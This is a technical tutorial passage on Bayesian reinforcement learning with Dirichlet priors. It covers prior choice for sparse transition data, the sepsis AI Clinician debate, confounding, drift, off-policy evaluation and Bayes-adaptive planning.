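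Song and colleagues also found that guarding against unfavourable models can reduce reward, in experiments where an agent learned while acting. In a six-state version of RiverSwim, an agent that used the tenth percentile stayed near the start, collecting a reward of 0.005 per step, while one that used the median reached the distant reward more often. In a ten-state version, agents stayed near the start whether they used the tenth percentile, the 30th percentile or the median. Part of this loss comes from not exploring, and that part does not arise when the data are fixed and the policy does not learn.

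In another test, a shortcut across a frozen lake usually led into a hole that was difficult to leave. Some caution helped here. The 30th percentile generally did better than the median, but the 10th could do worse than the 30th. An adaptive rule that began cautiously and became more optimistic about rarely tried actions did well in both environments.

Han and colleagues' results are also mixed. They trained agents on the coin game with a 60% chance of heads, then tested them with chances from 30% to 90%. Using CVaR instead of the average as the outer measure reduced the worst cost across these tests. But the cautious version lost more when they used their method to manage the risk of selling options on two Chinese share indices over one year. On the CSI 300, it lost 401 yuan, while the version that used the posterior average lost 96. On the SSE 50, the losses were 190 and 99 yuan. Each index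 test used a single historical price path, so neither can show whether caution would have helped in the bad cases it is meant for.

However, some harm is irreversible. Gains from some decisions can offset losses from others only if the decision-maker survives to make more of them. A firm that goes bankrupt cannot benefit from later successes, and a good result for one patient does not undo the death of another. Behzadian and colleagues cite medicine and robotics as fields that need high confidence in a policy before deployment.

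Choosing the policy with the best average value can also guard against such harm if the rewards reflect how bad it is. If bankruptcy has a large enough negative reward, that policy will avoid it unless its probability is tiny. This works when the decision-maker can put a number on the harm and trusts the posterior probability of the models that cause it. With few data, the second condition is often harder to meet, because the prior largely determines the probabilities of extreme models.

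Cautious criteria also depend on the prior, but sometimes less strongly than the average does. The extra imaginary break reverses the decision based on the average but lowers the tenth percentile only from 1.60 to 1.43, and a cautious owner would sell with or without it.

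## Choosing a prior when most transitions have never been seen

The machine has two possible next states, so a uniform prior adds two imaginary observations to the four real ones. The sepsis problem has 752 possible next states, so a uniform prior adds 752 imaginary observations for every state and action, while some treatments have only five real ones. The choice of prior can then determine which treatment looks best.

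### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Suppose doctors tried a treatment five times on patients in a certain state, and all five patients died. With a pseudo-count of α for each of K possible next states, the posterior mean probability of death is

(5 + α) / (5 + Kα)

A uniform prior sets α = 1 for each of the 752 states. After five deaths in five observed transitions, the estimated probability of death is only 6/757, or 0.8%. The other 751 states share the remaining 99.2%, although none of them has been observed after this treatment. The estimate would reach 50% only after 750 patients in a row had died.

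The estimate also depends on how many states the researchers divided patients into, which is a modelling decision and contains no information about the treatment. With 100 states instead of 752, the same five deaths would give an estimate of 5.7%.

A uniform prior strongly favors unpredictable transitions, even though it treats all lists of probabilities as equally plausible, because almost all lists of 752 probabilities spread the probability widely. Entropy measures this spread and converts to an equivalent number of equally likely outcomes. Under the uniform prior, that number has a 95% probability of being between about 474 and 513 before any data. Anyone who adopts this prior is therefore almost certain that the next state is about as unpredictable as a draw from 500 equally likely states.

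Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, make this argument about near-uniform Dirichlet priors in general, and call the results "disastrous" when data are scarce. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) adds that the posterior intervals for entropy are too narrow, because they reflect a narrow prior rather than strong evidence. An analyst who looks only at their width would not notice the problem.

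### Dividing the pseudo-count by the number of states

The easiest remedy is to give each of the K possible next states a pseudo-count of 1/K, so that the imaginary observations add up to one however large K is. With the five deaths, the estimated probability of death is then 83%.

*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) recommends roughly this value. Its example has 1,000 possible outcomes and three observations, two of one outcome and one of another. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that here adds 1/2 to each outcome's count, gives the two observed outcomes a combined probability of only 0.8%. A pseudo-count of 1/1,000 per outcome gives them about 50% and 25%.

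Berger and colleagues start with the case where only one outcome is of interest. A standard analysis then gives its probability a Beta posterior whose parameters are the number of times the outcome occurred and the number of times it did not, each plus 1/2. No single Dirichlet prior reproduces this posterior for every outcome at once, so they looked for the shared pseudo-count that comes closest on average and found that it was about 1/K.

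This prior also assumes that each action usually leads to one or two states. Before any data, two transitions from the same state and action have a 50% chance of ending in the same state, compared with 0.3% under the uniform prior. This assumption poorly describes a treatment whose effects vary. If five patients moved to five different states, the sixth would have only a 17% chance of moving to a new one under this prior.

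*Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) argues that looking for a good automatic prior is hopeless when there are three observations and about 1,000 unknown probabilities.

### Fitting the pseudo-count to the data

An analyst can also let the data choose α. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the recorded transitions, averaged over all the transition probabilities that the prior allows. For one state and action with N records, of which n_j led to state j, it is

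p(data | α) = [Γ(Kα) / Γ(Kα + N)] × Π over j of [Γ(α + n_j) / Γ(α)]

The analyst multiplies this over all pairs of state and action and picks the α that makes the product largest. (The version printed by Valdettaro and Faisal has an extra exponent on the second factor, apparently a misprint.)

The formula equals the probability of the first record, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each of these predictions uses the posterior mean at that point. A good α therefore predicts each record well from the earlier ones.

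The best-fitting pseudo-count can differ greatly between rows. The five deaths are over 500 million times more probable with a pseudo-count of 1/752 than with 1, whereas five transitions to five different states are about 118 times more probable with 1 than with 1/752. If all rows share one pseudo-count, the fitted value is a compromise between them and may describe few of them well.

Berger and colleagues also warn that the marginal likelihood does not fall to zero as α grows, so it may have no maximum. For example, if five transitions lead to five different states, the likelihood keeps rising as α increases. They prefer to give α its own prior and maximise its posterior.

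An analyst can also average over α instead of choosing one value. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* describes Nemenman and colleagues' mixture of Dirichlet priors, which is weighted to make the prior distribution of entropy approximately uniform. If the mixture is applied to each row separately, each row can have its own likely range of α. Numerical integration then gives a probability of death of about 92% after the five deaths.

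### A prior over which next states are possible

In *Efficient Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Large Discrete Domains*, Friedman and Singer use a three-level prior that separates the question of which next states are possible from the question of how probable each one is. An ordinary Dirichlet prior combines the two questions.

1. The number of possible next states, k, has its own distribution.
2. For a given k, every set of k states is equally plausible.
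3. Within the chosen set, the probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution with pseudo-count α. States outside the set have probability zero.

There are 2^752 possible sets, far too many to list, but the formula only needs their sizes. If the N records contain k₀ different next states, the posterior weight of size k is proportional to

P(k) × [k! / (k − k₀)!] × [Γ(kα) / Γ(kα + N)]

where P(k) is the prior probability of that size. Take α = 1 and treat all sizes as equally plausible at first. After the five deaths, there is a 60% probability that death is the only possible outcome, a 20% probability that there are two possible outcomes, and a 20% probability that there are more. For a given k, the probability of death is 6/(k + 5), and averaging over k gives 90%.

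This prior also works when outcomes vary. If the five patients had moved to five different states, the next patient would have a more than 90% chance of moving to a state not yet seen, compared with 17% under a pseudo-count of 1/752.

Friedman and Singer tested the method by predicting the next character in computer files, with 170 megabytes of training data. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, was 28.02, compared with 28.19 and 28.20 for two standard techniques. It did slightly better than they did on pairs of characters that had occurred in training, but far worse on new pairs, where its perplexity was 3,813 and theirs were 142 and 803. In a medical model, a rare transition that has not yet occurred may be the one that matters most. The test is also weak evidence about problems with five records per row, because its training set was large.

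The paper suggests using the prior for MDPs, and Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) do so in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*. They expect most actions to lead to only a few states, and point out that with an ordinary Dirichlet prior, it may take many examples to learn that the other states are very unlikely.

The second level is the least realistic. In the sepsis problem, a patient close to death is more likely to move to another severe state than to a healthy one, yet the prior treats all unseen states alike. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) uses a prior with more structure to generate artificial MDPs for training a neural network. Each action leads to between one and six states. In most of these MDPs, the possible next states come from the nearest neighbours on a chain, grid or mesh.

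### Ruling out every unseen state

A more drastic option is to set the pseudo-counts to zero. This prior is improper, meaning that its density has an infinite total and so cannot be scaled to one. If every outcome has occurred at least once, the posterior is an ordinary Dirichlet distribution. For the machine, three survivals and one break give Beta(3, 1), with a mean survival probability of 0.75.

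If any outcome has a count of zero, the posterior is improper too, as Berger and colleagues point out. With 752 possible next states and only a few records, some counts are certain to be zero. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by defining the probability of any outcome with a count of zero as zero and putting a Dirichlet distribution on the probabilities of the rest.

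Under this definition, the five deaths make death certain, so every sampled model contains the same row. That may be tolerable here, but if all five patients had recovered, the method would treat recovery as certain too and show no epistemic uncertainty after only five cases. The bootstrap has the same weakness, as in the example of four survivals.

### The intensive-care case

Valdettaro and Faisal had to choose a prior for a real dataset. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatments for sepsis, from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Valdettaro and Faisal took their states, 25 treatments and five-record minimum from this system. They compared its policy, which is optimal under the maximum-likelihood model, with one they chose using their gradient method to maximise the posterior expected value.

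The researchers first fitted a single pseudo-count to all the rows by marginal likelihood and got 0.072. This is much smaller than 1, but over 752 states it adds up to 54 imaginary observations per row. Under the resulting posterior, transitions were close to random. In one state, the estimated probability of survival was about 0.6 under the original policy and 0.8 under the new one. The researchers traced this apparent gain to a treatment that doctors had tried only a few times and that had always failed.

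An invented example shows how this can happen. A patient is in a bad state, and doctors have used two treatments there. All 5 patients who received the rare treatment died. Of the 500 who received the common one, 100 recovered and 400 died. Suppose that the average chance of survival in the 750 states other than recovery and death is 70%. The priors then lead to these estimates:

| Prior | Probability that the rare treatment leads directly to death | Survival with the rare treatment | Survival with the common treatment |
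|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per state | 0.8% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.072 per state | 8.6% | 64% | 25% |
| 1/752 per state | 83% | 12% | 20% |
| Friedman and Singer's | 90% | 7% | 20% |
| Observed states and death, 1 each | 100% | 0% | 20% |

With either of the first two priors, the treatment that killed everyone looks like the better choice. Most of its estimated value comes from imaginary transitions to states that are on average much better than the patient's current one. The common treatment has enough records to outweigh many of its imaginary transitions, so its estimate is lower.

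Valdettaro and Faisal adopted the last prior in the table. For each state and treatment, it allows only the next states seen in the records plus death, and gives each a pseudo-count of 1. An unseen state can no longer raise a treatment's value, because the only unseen outcome allowed is death, the worst one.

Including death as a possible outcome penalizes treatments with few records. If five patients moved to three different states and none died, the estimated probability of death is 1/9, or 11%. If fifty patients moved to ten different states and none died, it is 1/61, or 1.6%. A treatment therefore needs a reasonable number of good results before it looks attractive.

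Under this prior, the new policy's estimated probability of survival was about 2.1% higher than the original policy's when averaged across states rather than patients, and 17.8% higher in the state with the largest gain. Nobody treated patients according to either policy, so these figures are not patient outcomes.

The comparison also favoured the new policy because, as in the gridworld test, Valdettaro and Faisal scored both policies in the model they had used to optimise the new one. The size of the gain shows that the choice of method makes a noticeable difference under this prior, but not that more patients would survive. Valdettaro and Faisal describe sensitivity to the prior as a key limitation and leave open how to choose a prior that works well on real problems.

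### Does a pessimistic prior confuse belief with preference?

Bayesian decision theory keeps the probability of an outcome separate from its desirability. Adding an imaginary death to every row seems to break this rule, because the researchers chose death for being the worst outcome. Tiapkin and colleagues do the opposite to encourage an agent to explore. They add imaginary transitions to an invented state with a higher reward than any real one, which makes untested actions attractive.

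Building caution into the prior causes practical problems. A hospital could not safely use the pessimistic model to forecast how many patients will die, because its death probabilities are deliberately too high wherever data are scarce. If the hospital then chose a policy by the tenth percentile of its value, it would be applying caution twice without knowing how much protection it had gained. An analyst who wants caution could instead combine a realistic prior with a cautious criterion, which keeps the degree of caution visible.

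The main reply is that a symmetric prior is also a substantive belief, and often a worse one. If every state gets a pseudo-count of 0.072, a dying patient's unseen transitions to near-perfect health and to another severe state are equally likely, which no doctor believes. But a patient with sepsis can die from almost any state, even if no death appears in five records.

This reply is a good reason to reject the symmetric prior, but it does not justify the number of imaginary deaths chosen. The analyst can test that number by setting some records aside, fitting the model to the rest, and comparing the predicted and actual death rates for treatments with few records. If the model predicts that 11% will die and only 3% do, the prior is too pessimistic as a belief about death rates, and anyone using it should describe it as a safety margin.

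### Asking experts

Experts often know more about transitions than a symmetric prior expresses, even if they can't give exact probabilities. *Optimising Learning with Transferable Prior Information* (Sunmola, 2012) develops ways to use such knowledge. If an expert states that a probability lies between two limits, the prior is a truncated Dirichlet distribution, which has the usual shape inside the limits and zero density outside them. An expert might instead state only that one transition is more probable than another.

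Sunmola also uses records from earlier, similar problems. A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, which for a Dirichlet distribution means multiplying the old counts by that number. Suppose the machine's owner has 40 records from an older make, 30 of them survivals, and gives each old record a tenth of the weight of a new one. The old records then count as 3 survivals and 1 break, and the posterior changes from Beta(4, 2) to Beta(7, 3). To choose the weight, Sunmola measures how well the old data match imaginary data that satisfy the expert's constraints. In experiments with gridworlds and a maintenance problem, both kinds of information could improve an agent's performance while it was learning.

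A wrong constraint can do more damage than a wrong pseudo-count, because no amount of data can correct a prior that gives zero density to the true probability.

### Learning from what experts choose

Experts also reveal knowledge through their actions. If competent doctors never use a treatment in some state, it is probably worse than the ones they do use. The ordinary posterior does not include this information, because the rule that chose the actions cancels out of the calculation as long as it does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Bayesian inverse transition learning assumes the rule does depend on them, because the experts knew roughly how their actions would turn out.

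Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, start with the ordinary Dirichlet posterior and keep only the sampled models that are consistent with the expert's behaviour. In these models, the actions the expert uses in a state are close to each other in value, and all other actions are worse by at least a chosen margin ε.

They tested this on an artificial MDP with 15 states, a terminal state and 6 actions. The low-data setting had 15 episodes and the high-data setting had 300, each with at most 20 steps. For every policy, they added up over all the states how much value its choice of action lost compared with the best action. These are the averages over 1,000 datasets when the expert used more than one action in 6 of the 15 states:

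| Policy | Loss with 15 episodes | Loss with 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of optimal policies from the ordinary posterior | 143.5 | 101.5 |
| Optimal policy for the mean model | 65.9 | 20.1 |
| Average of optimal policies from the constrained posterior | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| The expert's own policy | 9.4 | 9.4 |

Most of this improvement follows from the set-up. The researchers gave the method the expert's complete policy, and the constraints rule out any model that leads to actions the expert doesn't use, so the method avoided serious mistakes in 100% of cases. Copying the expert would have done equally well with 15 episodes, but with 300 the method did slightly better than the expert because the data helped it choose among the expert's actions. In states with several such actions, it chose the best one 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the mean model.

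Benac and colleagues computed the best policy for each sampled model and averaged those policies, which can give a lot of probability to bad actions. Their poor result for the ordinary posterior is therefore not evidence against maximising posterior expected value, which is a different method.

*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) no longer assumes that the expert's policy is known. It treats every action recorded in a state as acceptable and every other action there as bad. On data from patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database, the method's policy chose an acceptable treatment in every state, compared with 51% of states for the ordinary posterior. The constraints again guarantee this score, which measures agreement with the clinicians rather than patient outcomes.

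The assumption is hard to meet when data are scarce. Five records in a state can contain at most five of 25 treatments, and the method would treat the other 20 as inferior even if doctors use some of them regularly. It also can't discover that a treatment nobody uses is better than the standard one. The extra information may not help if the goal changes. In one set of random MDPs where the rewards changed but the transition probabilities did not, the method chose a near-optimal action in 38% of states, compared with 46% for planning with lightly smoothed frequencies.

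### How to check whether the prior matters

No prior is right for every problem, so an analyst should check, without collecting new data, how much the chosen policy depends on the prior.

1. List several priors that an informed person could defend. For the sepsis data, these might be a pseudo-count of 1/752, Friedman and Singer's prior, and the observed states plus death. Include at least one that is not symmetric.
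2. Draw models from each prior before adding any data, and look at them. If a dying patient often recovers in one step, discard the prior.
3. Find the best policy under each remaining posterior.
4. Calculate the posterior expected value of every policy under every posterior, not only the one it was chosen for. A policy that comes close to the best under all of them is a safer choice than one that wins under its own prior and does badly under the others.
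5. List the states where the recommended action changes, with the number of records for each action. These are the places where more data or an expert's opinion would be most useful.
6. Set some records aside and compare how well the priors predict them. Do this separately for rows with few and many records, because good predictions in the well-recorded rows can hide bad ones elsewhere.

The machine's owner can assign the same pseudo-count to survival and breaking, and vary its size. The posterior expected value of keeping the machine is 4.11 with a pseudo-count of 0, 3.39 with 1/2, 3.00 with 1, and 2.59 with 2. The sale price is 2.7, so the owner sells the machine if the pseudo-count is 2 and keeps it under the other three priors.

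The owner can also check how far the prior must move to change the decision. Starting from the uniform prior, raising the pseudo-count for a break from 1 to about 1.36 changes it. An owner who can't say whether adding about a third of an imaginary break is reasonable should treat the two options as roughly equal or look for a fifth record.

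## Errors that the posterior does not measure

A Dirichlet posterior measures the error from having a limited sample of transitions. It assumes that the analyst has chosen the right states, actions and rewards, and that the transition probabilities stay the same. If any of these assumptions is wrong, more data can make the posterior narrower around a wrong answer. Comparing several priors won't reveal the problem if they all share the wrong assumption.

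### Two kinds of machine in one state

Suppose half the machines in a fleet survive each period with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. The records do not distinguish the two kinds, so the analyst puts all the machines in one "running" state. The firm follows every machine until it breaks. On average, a durable machine provides ten transitions and a fragile one provides two, including one break each. Together, one machine of each kind provides 12 transitions on average, ten of which are survivals. The pooled survival rate converges to 10/12, which gives a value of 4.0 at a discount factor of 0.9.

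A new machine is equally likely to be durable, worth 5.26, or fragile, worth 1.82, so the true average is about 3.54. The pooled value is too high because durable machines make up half the fleet but provide five-sixths of the transitions.

With a uniform prior and records in exactly these proportions, the posterior for the value of a new machine narrows as follows:

| Machines followed | Transitions | Middle 95% of the posterior |
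|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| 20,000 | 120,000 | 3.97 to 4.03 |

Only the first interval contains the true average. If someone offers 3.8 for a new machine, an owner with 1,200 transitions would calculate a 90% probability that keeping it is better, even though selling is actually better.

The error also depends on how the firm collected the data. If it had watched each machine for only one period, the pooled survival rate would have been 0.7 and the value 2.70, which is too low. The rule for when to stop collecting data would cancel out of the posterior if the model were correct, but because the model is wrong, the rule determines which wrong answer the posterior converges on.

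Records of each machine's age would show that the one-state model is wrong, because it implies the same survival rate at every age. About 70% of new machines survive their first period, 76% of those survive the second, and 81% of those still running survive the third. The rate rises because fragile machines tend to fail earlier. Adding age to the state would give the correct value of 3.54. Another solution is to treat the kind of machine as a hidden variable and update the probability of each kind as the machine runs.

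Comparing average lifetimes would not reveal the fault, because the average is six periods in both the fleet and the pooled model. But 30% of the real machines break in their first period, compared with 17% in the model.

### The AI Clinician's states and rewards

The same problem came up in a dispute about the AI Clinician, which represents each four hours of a patient's stay as a single state. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that transitions based only on the current state leave out the trends that doctors use to judge what a patient needs. They also argued that four hours is too long. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure could collapse, then recover after doctors give a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. The record might show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving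 the drug.

They also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied with results from 2.5 million simulated patients. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the data.

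These matches are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose an analyst fits a model to complete records using observed frequencies, then simulates it with the same starting states and the doctors' treatment frequencies. The average number of visits to each state, the average length of stay and the mortality rate will all match the records even if the Markov assumption is false. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, replicated the model and compared the whole distribution of lengths of stay. The real distribution was bell-shaped, while the simulated one peaked at very short stays and declined steadily from there.

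Ji and colleagues traced part of this mismatch to how the AI Clinician's data were prepared for long stays. The preparation cut off every record after 20 steps and added a transition to recovery or death, depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The model does not track elapsed time, so it could match the total number of endings only by making them too probable at earlier steps. Among simulated patients who survived, 52.8% left intensive care while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Some of that gap comes from the learned policy, which prescribes vasopressors more often than doctors do.

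A Dirichlet posterior can help with another fault they found, the policy's preference for rarely used treatments. In one state, all six patients who received the rare treatment it recommended survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the usual one, so the observed frequencies favour the rare treatment. If we look only at survival and use a uniform prior, the posterior means are 87.5% for the rare treatment and 91.4% for the usual one, which reverses the ranking. Calculations like this cannot correct the states or the artificial endings.

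Komorowski and colleagues accepted that a four-hour time step is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between having enough data and capturing rapid changes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, but only with one of the two learning methods tested. The evaluation was also retrospective.

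The posterior doesn't measure errors in the rewards either. The AI Clinician is rewarded only for survival, usually at 90 days, and Jeter and colleagues wanted it rewarded for healthy blood pressure as well. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. But survival can also be the wrong goal. Ji and colleagues describe a patient with advanced lung cancer who, together with his family and doctors, eventually chose comfort over further aggressive treatment.

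### Hidden reasons for a treatment

A confounder is a factor that affects both the recorded action and its outcome, such as the unrecorded severity in the earlier example of doctors who gave a stronger drug to sicker patients. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state are severely ill, and the doctors give most of them the strong drug and most of the others a weak one:

| | Strong drug | Weak drug |
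|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 270 of 450 survive (60%) | 20 of 50 survive (40%) |
| Mild patients | 45 of 50 survive (90%) | 360 of 450 survive (80%) |
| All patients | 315 of 500 survive (63%) | 380 of 500 survive (76%) |

The strong drug is better for both groups, and giving it to everyone would save 75% of patients. But the analyst has only the bottom row, and with uniform priors, the posterior probability that the strong drug is better is less than 1 in 100,000. The model predicts that giving everyone the weak drug would raise survival from 69.5% to 76%, but survival would actually fall to 60%.

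*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that better-informed clinicians may achieve better outcomes even when the model gives their policy a lower value. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that adding good-quality offline data does not help when key factors are hidden.

The best remedy is to record severity, perhaps by going back to the doctors' notes, and include it in the state. A small randomised trial would also reveal the fault, because chance rather than severity would decide who gets each drug. Another option is to use proxies, which are recorded measurements correlated with the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this in a dosing problem where patients differ in their unrecorded sensitivity to a drug. As confounding grew stronger, the policy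 that used proxies continued to do well, while the standard one got worse. The approach depends on the proxies capturing enough of the hidden factor.

If none of these options is available, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong the confounding would have to be to change the decision. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, which limits the factor by which a hidden variable can change the odds of receiving a treatment. In the example, the odds of getting the strong drug are 1 to 1 overall, but 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the factor is 9. An analyst who allows for a factor of 9 can conclude only that survival would be between 35% and 79% if everyone received the strong drug, and between 42% and 87% if everyone received the weak one.

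The two ranges start to overlap at a factor of about 1.5, so even modest confounding would make it unclear which policy is better. The factor cannot be estimated from the records, so the analyst has to judge how large it could plausibly be. Jin and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case result within that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats a wide range as a reason to collect data that would resolve the confounding.

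### Probabilities that change after data collection

Suppose the machine's owner has 400 old records, 300 of which record a survival. The manufacturer then switches to a cheaper part, and the survival probability falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The value of keeping a machine therefore falls from 3.08 to 2.17, below the sale price of 2.7. The posterior from the old records gives almost no weight to a survival probability of 0.6.

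The owner might not notice even after collecting 40 new records, 24 of them survivals. Adding these to the old records gives 324 survivals in 440, and the probability that selling is better is still only about 5%. The posterior is also slightly narrower than before, although the new records conflict with the old ones.

The owner could detect the change from the records' dates. Based on the old records, the probability of 24 or fewer survivals in 40 is about 3%, which should make the owner suspicious. A richer model would let the probabilities drift over time or give old records less weight. If each old record counts for a tenth of a new one, the posterior expected value falls to about 2.56 and the owner sells. But discounting old records wastes information if nothing has changed.

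In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) estimate an interval for each transition probability that can widen again when new data conflict with the old. This lets the model adapt when the environment changes, but the analyst must already know which transitions are possible. The method also needs new data, so it can't detect a change that happened after the dataset ended.

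*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice can make sepsis models less accurate. A new policy can cause such a change. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a policy that departs from past practice may lead to a different mix of patients, for whom the model is unreliable.

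### Rows with a common cause

The product posterior treats the rows of the transition matrix as independent. If the rows share a cause, this can make a policy look much safer than it is. Suppose a firm buys ten new types of machine that all depend on the same part. The part survived three of four tests, and the firm uses those results as the starting counts for every type, so each row has the posterior Beta(4, 2).

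If the ten survival probabilities were independent, overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel out, and the probability that their average is below 0.5 would be under 1%. But if the part determines all ten, the firm has counted the same four tests ten times. There is then only one unknown probability, and the chance that it is below 0.5 is 19%.

A hierarchical model would give the rows a shared unknown component as well as their own differences. Records from several types would help reveal the fault. If the rows were independent, each type would have about an even chance of doing worse than its median forecast, and the probability of at least nine of the ten doing so would be about 1%. However, one batch of parts provides little information about how much batches vary, so the firm would need records from several batches to estimate that.

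### Right on average or right for one MDP

Even when the model's structure is correct, a 90% posterior interval is guaranteed to contain the true value in 90% of datasets only on average over the prior, not for every possible MDP. Suppose θ is drawn from the uniform prior, a machine owner collects four transitions, and the analyst computes the middle 90% of the posterior. Over many repetitions with a new θ each time, exactly 90% of the intervals will contain the true θ, a property called Bayesian calibration.

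Frequentist coverage instead holds θ fixed and repeats only the data collection. The same intervals then have very different success rates:

| True θ | Datasets whose interval contains θ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 0.75 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 81% |
| 0.995 | 0% |

Four survivals give the highest possible interval, which ends at 0.990. For very reliable machines, with θ above that limit, the interval therefore always excludes the truth. This is consistent with the 90% average because such values of θ are rare under a uniform prior, though they may be common in a well-run factory.

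When the prior used for planning matches the one that generates the MDPs, no method of choosing a fixed policy from the same data can achieve a higher average true value than exactly maximising the posterior expected value. Good results in Valdettaro and Faisal's test on random MDPs therefore mainly show that the optimiser comes close to this maximum.

A harder test would use MDPs that violate the assumptions, for example by merging two kinds of machine into one state before giving the analyst the data. To measure coverage, a researcher could fix one MDP, simulate 1,000 datasets from it, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the policy's true value.

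### Checking the model against records

A posterior predictive check looks for patterns in the data that the fitted model would rarely produce:

1. Draw a model from the posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size, collected in the same way.
3. Calculate a statistic that the fitting does not automatically reproduce, such as the share of machines that break in their first period.
4. Repeat many times and see where the real statistic falls among the simulated ones.

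With 200 machines from the mixed fleet, about 60 break in their first period. The pooled model predicts about 33, give or take 6, so the model's fault is obvious. With ten machines, about three do, and roughly a quarter of the simulated datasets would have at least that many. The check would probably miss the fault, even though the error in the value is just as large. Passing the check with a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

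Zhao recommends splitting the data by date and by hospital when holding out records to test the model, because a random split mixes old and new records and hides drift. But no split reveals confounding if doctors everywhere choose treatments in the same way. In the drug example, data from new patients would show the same misleading survival rates of 63% and 76%.

Testing a new policy on old records is harder still, since doctors often chose different treatments. The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient the weight

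w = Π over steps of π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

and takes the weighted average of the outcomes. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy count the most. Jeter and colleagues noticed that under this method, a policy of giving no drugs at all outscored the doctors in most of the study's 500 runs.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients, because the method discards everyone who received a drug. They added that the AI Clinician avoids this bias because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors do. Discarding the treated patients explains the strange result, but it also means that the method can rank a bad policy above the doctors when the recorded state does not fully capture how ill patients are. A policy that prescribes more drugs could still score too high because of a different selection of patients.

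However, Komorowski and colleagues were right that Jeter and colleagues, their critics, had not reproduced the original study. The critics used their own code, one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

Importance sampling estimates can also depend on very few patients, even when the dataset is large. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, only about one patient in a million will match a deterministic policy for 20 steps. Researchers measure how much usable data remains with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's importance weight. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports effective sample sizes of 3 for a group of 2,531 patients and 8 for an external group of 274, and concludes that these are too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable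 certainty.

Zhao points out that using several estimators does not solve the problem if they share the same assumptions. He recommends moving from retrospective tests to silent deployment, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody follows, and then to limited decision support and controlled trials. Silent deployment can reveal drift and recording errors, but it can't show what would happen if doctors followed the advice, which a randomised trial can.

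## Bayes-adaptive planning: policies that learn after deployment

An agent that continues learning after deployment can keep adding the transitions it observes to the counts. It can also plan for this by working out what it might learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge later. The Bayes-adaptive MDP is the standard model for this kind of planning.

### Adding the counts to the state

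Let φ(s, a, s′) be a posterior count, meaning the prior's pseudo-count plus the number of recorded transitions from s to s′ under action a. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define a Bayes-adaptive MDP as an enlarged MDP whose state is the pair (s, φ), which combines the physical state with the whole table of counts. The actions and rewards stay the same. When the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′, one count goes up by one and the others do not change. The transition rule is therefore

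P(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / φ₀(s, a)

if φ′ is the old table with one added to φ(s, a, s′), and zero for any other table. Here φ₀(s, a) is the sum of the counts in the row, so the fraction is the posterior mean.

The enlarged MDP has no unknown probabilities, because the uncertainty about the model is now part of the state. It has an ordinary Bellman equation:

V*(s, φ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ [φ(s, a, s′) / φ₀(s, a)] × V*(s′, φ′) }

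The sum runs over all next states s′. A policy that achieves this value in every enlarged state is called Bayes-optimal.

The mean model uses the same one-step probabilities, and the only difference is the φ′ on the right-hand side. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) point out in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that if φ replaces φ′, the agent can still update its counts and replan after every step, but it never chooses an action for what it might learn.

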